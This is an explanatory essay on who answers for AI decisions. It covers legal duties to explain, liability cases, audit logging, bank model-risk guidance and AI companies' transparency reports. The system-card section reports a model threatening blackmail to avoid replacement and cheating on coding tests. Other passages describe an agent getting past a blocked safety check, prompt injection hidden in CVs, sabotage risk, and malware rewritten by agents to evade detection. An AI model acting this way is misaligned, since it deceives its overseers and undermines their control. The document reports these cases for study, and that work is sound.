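However, the explanation doesn't have to be detailed. The official commentary on Regulation B advises against listing more than four reasons. A lender does not have to describe how a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also lets lenders select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using either the average for applicants who barely passed or the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, just as Shapley shares change with the reference applicant.

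Still, if the bank cited the bakery owner's trading history when her postcode had mattered most, she could sue for her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal fees. But she could not tell from the letter itself that it was false, and would probably need a regulator's inspection or documents from a lawsuit to find out.

### Colorado and California

April would get much less from federal law, since no general American rule requires employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. Some states have tried to change this for automated decisions.

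Colorado passed the broadest such law in 2024. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and several other services. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the main reasons, how and how much the AI system contributed, what kinds of data it used and where the data came from. The affected person could correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties.

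Lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and then replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which is narrower and appears set to take effect on 1 January 2027. Employers should therefore check the current text before relying on descriptions of the 2024 law. The original is most useful as an example of a legal explanation that a person could act on, because it combined a right to reasons with a right to correct the file.

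California's privacy agency finalised rules in September 2025 on automated technology that businesses use for significant decisions, including hiring and lending. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it and let them opt out in many cases. On request, they must also explain the technology's logic and how it led to the outcome, though they may leave out trade secrets. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

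The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them by involving someone who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Herbert might sometimes meet this test. California thus accepts a competent human reviewer as a substitute for an explanation to the applicant, whereas Baum and colleagues see the reviewer as the person who most needs an explanation.

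The regulators at least defined the human's role by what he knows and can do, so someone who approves whatever the software recommends does not qualify. But rejected applicants cannot easily find out how carefully Herbert read their files, and the employer benefits from making his review sound more thorough than it was.

### Compensation without an explanation

An explanation of a decision is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court, according to *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry. The lack of one is a serious problem under traditional liability law, because someone injured by a product usually has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. With an opaque model, she may be unable to prove either.

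The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to reduce this difficulty. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Consider the patient in Lang and colleagues' example, who died after an AI system classified a malignant tumour as benign. Suppose the developer first sold the system in 2027. Her family would still have the burden of proof, but the directive would help them in several steps:

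1. They present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the system was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the family proves that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the death.
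4. If the developer discloses everything but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the death, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The fourth step is the most important for opaque models. According to the directive's recitals, the family should not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link hard to prove. The court can also require the developer to present its evidence in an understandable form. In effect, the company that chose to sell the model has to deal with its complexity, instead of the family.

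This does not make developers liable for every mistake, since nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic system to be perfect. The developer could argue, as in Cooper and colleagues' example, that the missed cancer was one of the errors it had expected. The family would have to show more than a single error, for example that the system performed much worse on patients like their relative.

The directive also answers part of Matthias's argument about the lift that kept learning after it was sold. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effects of the product's ability to learn. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the lift changed its own settings. It may still have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict that defence.

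But the executive stuck on the 34th floor would get nothing, because he lost only money. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither April nor the bakery owner could use it, however defective the software was.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law that might have helped April, the AI Liability Directive. People suing over someone's fault could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems, and in certain cases courts would have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

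That leaves national law and the GDPR. The Sozialministerium's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, a German-language legal opinion, discusses several ways to seek compensation in Austria, including the GDPR's damages rule, the country's equal treatment act and claims against the developer.

### The chatbot that misquoted the airline's policy

Courts have sometimes assigned responsibility without any explanation of what the AI did. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

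Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

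Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and nobody explained why it got the policy wrong. The tribunal did not need an explanation because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the policy, much as a judge can look up an invented citation. The decision binds no other court. The facts were also unusually simple because the correct answer existed in writing, whereas April has no written answer to compare her ranking with.

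### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley's case is much closer to hers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which supplies hiring systems to many employers, and that every application failed. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

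Workday replied that it was not the employer and made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, to its software. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

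The reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA judgment. Both defendants supplied a recommendation and argued that the customer made the real decision. Each court looked at how much of the decision the customer had handed over in practice. Agency does not excuse the employers either, so both companies can be liable. This fits Kiener's view that sharing responsibility need not reduce it for anyone.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Lin held that they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people. That July she extended the action to cover applicants assessed by software from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. These rulings allow the case to continue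 but do not establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

The age claim rests on disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately affects a group, regardless of intent. Applicants can prove it by comparing rejection rates, as Krishnan recommends, without having to show why the system rejected any particular person. If they prove a significant difference, the defendant can still win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A company that cannot tell what its model relied on will struggle to show this.

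### When opacity counts against the company

The CJEU reached a similar result in 1989, in a Danish case that involved the employers' association for the company Danfoss but no computers. Danfoss workers received individual pay supplements but could not tell how the employer set them, and women earned less than men on average. The court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women on average earn less in a fairly large group of employees, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate.

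A later case concerned Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties. A German company twice rejected her for a job without interviewing her or giving reasons. In 2012 the CJEU held that EU equality law did not entitle her to information about the successful candidate. But it added that an employer's refusal to give any information could be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination.

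April could build on both cases if she were in Europe. Suppose she shows that the system ranks Black women lower on average, and Herbert's employer replies only that the ranking is too complex to explain. The employer may lose the case even though April has not proved why she didn't get the job, because the court can ask for a justification and the employer has none. The hard part for April would be getting the statistics, since a single applicant sees only her own result.

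| Law | Does a company have to explain? | What happens if nobody can? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Yes, for decisions that are in effect automated | An authority or court can order disclosure, and the person may claim damages for the breach |
| US credit rules | Yes, by giving the principal reasons | The lender breaks the law by refusing the application |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only to disclose evidence in a plausible claim | A court may presume a defect, and the manufacturer pays unless it rebuts this |
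| Law on negligent statements, as in Moffatt's case | No | The company pays if it took too little care |
| Anti-discrimination law | Not in general | Once there is good evidence of unequal treatment or effect, the company has to justify it and may fail |

The two approaches give companies different motives. A bank that must give a reason has a motive to give one that sounds acceptable and satisfies the regulator, and the applicant will rarely discover if it is false. A developer that must pay unless it can rebut a presumption needs an account that withstands questioning by the opponent's expert, and it may decide that a readable model is cheaper to defend. Liability therefore has some of the effect that supporters of explainability hope for, even though the law does not mention explanations.

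However, liability cannot replace an explanation when the law recognises no harm. If the bank marked the bakery owner down for her postcode, and this had nothing to do with race or another protected characteristic, she may have no claim to compensation anywhere. An accurate explanation would at least let her point out an error, apply to a lender that ignores postcodes, or complain to the bank's regulator about the rule.

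## What records does a company need to answer for an AI decision?

A company can only explain or defend a decision with the evidence it has kept. Jankov and Piernot (*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, 2026) warn that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence needed to do so. Herbert's employer uses the hiring system, but a software company built it, another company supplies the language model inside it, and a third may host that model. Each of them may have part of what April needs to know.

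According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the settings or the other steps that shaped the result. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system that the employer tested may behave differently months later. Without a log of the changes, the employer may be unable to tell which version ranked April.

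### What to keep

To reconstruct one decision, a company needs a record of:

- the version of the model
- the input, such as April's CV, and the prompt, meaning the instructions the model received with it
- any documents the system looked up, such as the job description, as they read on that day
- the configuration, including settings that control how much the model's answers vary
- the thresholds, such as the score needed for the shortlist
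- any later processing, such as a separate rule that deducts points
- what the human reviewer did, and her reasons
- the named owner of the system, and whoever approved each change to it

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological log of both technical details and human decisions, such as who allowed a team to skip a normal check, for how long and why. Engineers' tools already record many of the technical details but often omit approvals. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to investigate by piecing together versions, settings and approvals from configuration files, engineering logs and email threads.

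The named owner needs real authority. An article from the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, says many companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. It recommends recording who reviews the system's output, what they may decide, when they should intervene and who they can take problems to.

People with something to hide might edit the log, so Ojewale and colleagues link its entries with coded fingerprints. The software computes the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

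$$h_i = H(e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that gives a completely different result if anyone changes even one character. If a manager alters an entry from March, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But a company that controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute every fingerprint. To rule this out, it can regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider to keep.

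### April's rejection, reconstructed twice

April complains in June about a job rejection in March. Suppose the language model gave each CV a score out of 100, a separate rule deducted points for gaps in employment, and Herbert confirmed the rejection of everyone who scored below a cut-off.

If the employer logged only inputs and outputs, it can find April's CV, her final score of 68 and Herbert's confirmation. These show that the system didn't read another candidate's CV by mistake. But the cut-off in June is 65, so she seems to have qualified. An analyst runs her CV again and gets 77. Nobody can tell whether the supplier changed the model, someone edited the job description or the deductions, or the model varies from one run to the next. The only name in the log is Herbert's, so he is likely to get the blame.

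With the full record, the employer can see that the supplier replaced the model in May. The March version gave April's application 74 points, and the rule deducted six for an eight-month gap, which left it at 68, below the cut-off of 70. The head of recruitment had approved the deduction on 1 March and, a week later, had raised the cut-off from 65 to 70 to shorten the list, without asking anyone to test either change. Herbert opened April's file for 20 seconds and gave "below cut-off" as his reason.

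| Question | Inputs and outputs only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system read the right CV? | Yes | Yes |
| Which model scored her? | Unknown | The March version, since replaced |
| Did she miss the cut-off? | Unclear | Yes, with 68 points against 70 |
| What would have put her on the shortlist? | Unknown | No deduction, or the old cut-off |
| Who set those rules? | Unknown | The head of recruitment |
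| How did Herbert review her file? | He confirmed the rejection | He had it open for 20 seconds |
| Why did the model give her 74? | Unknown | Unknown, but the company may be able to test the same version |

The head of recruitment now bears the most responsibility. Deducting points for gaps can disadvantage women who have taken time off to have children, which is a good reason to test such a rule before using it. Herbert may be at fault for barely looking at the file, unless his managers gave him so many files that he had only 20 seconds for each. If the software company supplied the rule without a warning, it shares the responsibility.

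The employer may not welcome a record like this, since a court could order the employer to disclose it. But the record could also clear people of blame. If the deduction and the cut-off had both passed a proper test, the record would help the head of recruitment defend them.

### How banks keep track of models

Banks have kept records of this kind for longer than most companies. A US regulator issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997, and a broader framework, SR 11-7, governed how banks managed model risk from 2011. On 17 April 2026 three agencies withdrew both and issued a replacement, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

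The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main practices of the earlier guidance. A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand their risks. Before a model is first used, someone normally validates it by examining its design and assumptions. The bank then compares the model's predictions with what happens, and keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change. The bank also names the people responsible for each stage.

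The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get it changed. These experts serve as something like one of Bovens's forums within the bank. At Herbert's company, such an expert could have asked about the employment gaps before the rule affected anyone.

Banks also have to apply these practices to models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code or the data. They can still change the inputs to see how the output responds, or compare the results with those of another model.

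However, the 2026 guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and too fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. For now, the guidance would apply if a large American bank scored the bakery with a statistical model, but not if the bank used a language model to read the bakery's accounts and recommend a refusal.

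Simple rules are also outside its scope unless they are based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A deduction like the one that lost April her place might therefore never appear in an inventory, although it can decide the outcome. An inventory also describes models rather than individual decisions, so a bank could know exactly who validated its credit model and still have no record of which debts the model counted against the bakery owner.

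### Should a bank use a model it cannot explain?

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviews guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability, but the others imply it. For example, directors cannot challenge a model they do not understand, and validators cannot easily judge whether such a model's reasoning is sound.

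A company finds it harder to answer for a decision when it bought the model from someone else. In a 2024 survey by UK regulators, half the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from outside. Regulators disagree about what to do. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model with the best information it can get, while the United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

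Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators could let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. The bank would have to test often whether the model gives stable results, supervise it more closely and install "circuit breakers" that stop it automatically in extreme conditions. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could limit their use to certain kinds of lending or set a stricter minimum for the result.

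This is close to London's view that accuracy should come first, but with safeguards. It suits risks that fall mainly on the bank, which eventually learns whether it predicted losses correctly. It is less suitable for refusing loans, because the bank never learns whether a customer it turned away would have repaid. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that existing guidance on model risk largely neglects what banks owe to customers. In the United States, a waiver from a bank supervisor would not remove a lender's separate duty to give reasons for a refusal.

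### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act will make some records compulsory. According to *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies spot risks and major changes to the system and monitor how it works.

The article specifies what each entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The article has no such list for hiring and credit systems, so a developer could argue that a hiring system complies even if it doesn't log Herbert's reasons or who raised the cut-off.

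Developers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and a similar rule applies to deployers, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Other laws may require a different period. If April had complained in October instead of June, both companies might already have deleted the logs. Lawsuits can take far longer than six months. Mobley's case against Workday was about two years old when the judge allowed other applicants to join it.

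Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The supplier of the language model is usually neither the developer nor the deployer of the hiring system, so neither article would require the supplier to keep its logs of April's case. Both duties have been postponed to December 2027, like the act's other main rules for hiring and credit systems.

A company also needs to be able to find its logs. The IAPP article reports that most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep data, but many cannot prove that these policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. A company can test its records by picking an old rejection at random and trying to reconstruct the decision from them.

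### What buyers can demand from suppliers

Companies have to get some of the missing evidence through contracts. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the act. A July 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the supplies covered. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

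The agreement benefits the software company that built the hiring system. Herbert's employer, as a deployer, has to negotiate its own terms. It should ask for notice before the model changes, logs kept for as long as applicants can bring claims, a copy of the relevant entries when someone complains, and the ability to rerun old cases on the old version. A large employer may get all this, while a small one may have to accept the standard contract.

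The law may treat an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants as the developer, with all of a developer's duties. The company that made the chatbot must then supply technical documentation, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer that overlooks this restriction could take on a developer's duties without any right to the chatbot maker's help.

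Long supply chains create another difficulty, because the software company may not know who supplies its suppliers, and those companies may not know that their product helps to select job applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends that each company get the information from its direct supplier and pass it on. This is more practical than expecting the software company to sign a contract with everyone, but details can get lost at each step. He would also limit the duty to provide information to suppliers that have a direct contract with the developer concerning the high-risk system. That would spare many technology companies from requests they could not have foreseen, but it would leave the developer dependent on whatever its direct suppliers can obtain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or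 advised the research series, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

Suppliers can share some records and still protect their trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that they could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a supplier give customers a signed reference to an entry in its private log, along with basic facts such as the model version. In a dispute, an auditor can check that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, without reading the rest of the log.

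### When agents do the work

If Herbert's employer replaces its ranking system with AI agents, a single rejection may involve dozens of steps. One agent might read the CVs, another search the web for information about the candidates, and a third rank them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that each agent may log its work in a separate database with no links between them. An investigator could then see what the search agent found about April and where the ranking agent placed her, but not whether the finding affected her rank.

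A log can also omit the events that matter most. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and sends an email disclosing private information. The log contains the search and the email. It does not show that a safety check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent rewrote it and tried again, or that an employee approved the second version. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the rules, or who approved the email.

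Nian and colleagues note that one missing type of information can make a class of rules impossible to check. If a company requires a person to approve every rejection but its log has no place for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agents followed the rule, however many entries the log contains. The auditor also needs to know who gave each agent its task. Otherwise the log may show only the last agent in the chain, as April's basic log showed only Herbert.

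Better logging does not have to slow the agents down much. Nian and colleagues cite a system that intercepts each action, checks it against the company's rules and creates a signed record. In 1,000 trials the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The system also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. But its records captured only part of the chain of people and agents who had passed the task along.

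Researchers can sometimes recover missing information from the agents' text. One method slightly changes the statistics of each agent's word choice, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a separate test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored only 22% to 24% at identifying agents, while the other methods scored at most about 4%. Even when an auditor can identify which agent wrote a passage, that doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

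Even a complete log can be hard to use, because a reviewer must work out which of its many entries influenced the result. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) addresses this by linking an agent's conclusions to the actions and files that support them. The paper demonstrates the method on data analysis and programming, where a reviewer can often check the supporting evidence directly. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such tools, finds that many record an agent's sources or actions, but few combine these with records of what the agent remembered from earlier tasks and received from other agents.

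Agents also consult outside services that have no contract with the company. As Schnurr notes, the provider of a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Herbert's employer therefore has to save whatever its search agent read about April, because the web page may change before she complains.

### What the record leaves open

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their logs show the order of events but not what caused them. April's record shows that the model gave her 74 points, but not whether it would have given 85 to a white man with the same CV. If the supplier still offers the March version, the employer can test this by rerunning her case. If not, the employer may never find out, because even a saved chain of thought may not accurately reflect how the model reached its score.

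A full record also threatens privacy, because it would contain the CVs of thousands of rejected applicants. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal text as possible, restricting access to it and logging who looks at it. They suggest that fingerprints and short summaries can often replace full documents. But a fingerprint of April's CV can only confirm that a copy is genuine, and the employer cannot use it to recreate a deleted CV. To be able to rerun her case, the employer has to keep the CV itself for as long as she can bring a claim.

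These records can also harm employees. The log that records Herbert's 20-second review could help a manager find the reviewers who take longest and tell them to hurry. The employer should decide who may see such data, and for what purpose, before collecting it.

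## What do AI companies report about their systems?

Neither Herbert's employer nor its suppliers have to publish their logs of April's case, so outsiders have to rely on what AI companies choose to report or must report by law. Most of these reports are written for engineers, business customers, regulators or investors, and very few are for someone like April.

### Labels for data and models

Engineers used to pass datasets and trained models to one another with little documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed copying the electronics industry, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits and test results. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they collected it, whom it describes, whether those people consented, and which uses they advise against. The datasheets are meant for engineers who choose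 training data. If an engineer trains a hiring system on a company's old promotion records, and the datasheet states that the records include hardly any women, she can't claim that she had no way of knowing about the gap.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed documenting trained models with model cards. A model card is a page or two stating who built a model, what it is for, which uses are out of scope and how well it performs. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break the results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. In one of their examples, a system that detects smiles in photographs was wrong far more often when it classed older men as smiling than when it classed other people as smiling. Its overall accuracy would have hidden this difference.

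A card like this could have helped Herbert's employer before it bought the system. If the card had shown that the system ranked Black women lower than similar applicants, the employer would have had good reason to choose another, and would have found it hard to excuse buying this one anyway. US health regulators require a similar but longer list of 31 facts, though they are about to drop the requirement.

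IBM's FactSheets, which Matthew Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2018, cover a complete AI service, which may combine several models. They are based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer declares in its own name that a product meets certain standards. A FactSheet is therefore closer to a promise than a model card is, and a customer can complain if it proves false. But all of these formats were voluntary, and developers used them to describe their own work.

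### What a system card contains

OpenAI used the term "system card" in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2, and in March 2023 for GPT-4. The term refers to a system because users get a model together with filters, standing instructions and monitoring, so the developer tests these as well. System cards are much longer than model cards but not always more open. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the details of its training data from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

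Mitchell and colleagues had in mind models with one task, such as detecting smiles, whose accuracy a developer could measure for each group. Nobody can measure accuracy for every use of a general-purpose language model, so system cards concentrate instead on behaviour that would be dangerous or unwelcome in many settings.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. The models are now several generations old, but the card is a good example of what such a document covers. The introduction lists the kinds of training data: public web pages up to March 2025, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and text that Anthropic generated itself. It also explains the release decision. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter precautions against helping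 people make weapons, so it applied them.

The chapter on safeguards reports how often the models refuse harmful requests, how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and whether they rely on stereotypes. One bias test includes questions that the accompanying short text doesn't answer, such as which of two people did something wrong. A model fails if it picks someone by race or sex instead of answering that it can't tell.

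Another chapter covers models that act as agents. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. Opus 4 resisted 71% of such attacks on its own and 89% with additional safeguards. These figures matter to employers because applicants can hide instructions in a CV.

In the alignment assessment, Anthropic looked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. The remaining chapters discuss whether the model's welfare might matter, how often it cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem ("reward hacking"), and whether it has dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking.

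| Part of the card | Use to a deployer | Use to an affected person | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and release decision | Shows permitted uses | Little | Gives the company's grounds for releasing the model |
| Safeguards and bias | Shows how often the model refuses harmless work | A general sign of whether it relies on stereotypes | Evidence about misuse and discrimination |
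| Agents | Shows how much protection to add | Little | Evidence about security |
| Alignment | Gives reasons to limit the model's access and freedom | Little | Evidence about loss of control |
| Model welfare | Little | Little | Little |
| Reward hacking | Shows how carefully to check code | Little | Shows how far to trust test scores |
| Dangerous abilities | Explains why filters may block some work | Little | Helps to judge whether the safeguards fit the risk |

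The column for the affected person is nearly empty because a system card describes a model in general. A perfect result on the bias test for the language model that scored April would be mildly reassuring, but she lost the place because of the deduction for her employment gap and the higher cut-off. The employer added both after the supplier had finished testing, so they could not appear in any system card. The card also could not explain why the model gave her 74 points, since the supplier had never seen her CV or the job description.

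The card is more useful to the employer. When the supplier replaced the model in May, the employer might have noticed changes that called for a new test by comparing the old and new cards. A regulator can also check the card to see whether the employer used the model for something its developer had advised against.

### Reports about the company

Readers need a report about the company to find out who approved a system or what the company did after a failure. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all publish such reports, but disclose very different things in them.

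Microsoft released its second annual Responsible AI Transparency Report in June 2025. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* describes the main changes. The company extended its risk-scanning tools from text to images, audio, video and partly autonomous systems, tightened the checks before it deploys major models, and built a single workflow tool for these checks. Microsoft also has a specialist team that advises on sensitive uses, including those that could seriously affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, which would include hiring systems. Customers can learn from this what process a product should have gone through, but not which failures, if any, prompted the better checks.

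Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about who decides. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while products built on them go through separate expert reviews. A council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of more general AI. The report identifies committees rather than individuals, so a reader still can't tell who would be accountable for a particular launch.

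According to the report, Google also added harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous abilities it tests for. In Chrome, a second AI model now reviews an agent's proposed actions and can veto them, and users have to confirm payments and social media posts. In 2025, one team ran more than 350 exercises in which specialists tried to make Google's systems misbehave. That figure measures effort, and a reader would learn more from the number of serious problems the team found and how long Google took to fix them. Several of the case studies are about benefits such as flood warnings and eye screening. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the post that announced the report, Google executives Richardson and King (2026) write that responsibility is "not only about stopping bad outputs" but also about giving people broad access to useful tools.

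### A company that reports its own mistakes

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in addition to its system cards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets out what the report must contain. The report must cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. It must also mention noteworthy departures from the safety practices in the previous report. The company can remove sensitive passages but must say so.

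The policy is unusually clear about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

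Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than 60 pages to the risk that the company's own models might sabotage important work. It bases its argument on eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists ways these claims could be wrong. One of the models, Model 2, is not for sale, but employees use it heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders would probably not have learned about such a model from system cards alone, since a card usually accompanies a public release.

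The report's most serious admission is that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on its contractor feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises what happened. About 50,000 people worked on these platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could look up the flagged conversations later.

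Anthropic then had a Claude model read everything people had typed during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Employees read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. But the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had other similar problems it didn't know about. It also corrected its February report, which had overlooked the feedback platforms, and now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

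The August report also reveals that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including one of Anthropic's most capable, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had allowed this access for several weeks.

This account is much more useful to a reader than a count of exercises, because it explains what failed, for how long, how the company looked for damage and how its opinion changed. The search has an obvious weakness, because a model did most of the reading and people saw only the conversations it had selected. A regulator could ask how many dangerous conversations the model missed, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had reported only that it had "strengthened its safeguards".

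The company also had a Claude model compare a draft section with internal documents and messages, and published the model's criticisms. One was that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review is not independent, a limitation also noted in the model's output.

### Reports on misuse by customers

Anthropic's threat intelligence reports describe what other people do with its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and weapons development. In one operation, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it.

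Anthropic hopes that the misuse cases it reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns, and help governments and civil society understand the threats better. This aim fits the active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, the duty to prevent harm. The company writes that in each case it used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence where appropriate. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches.

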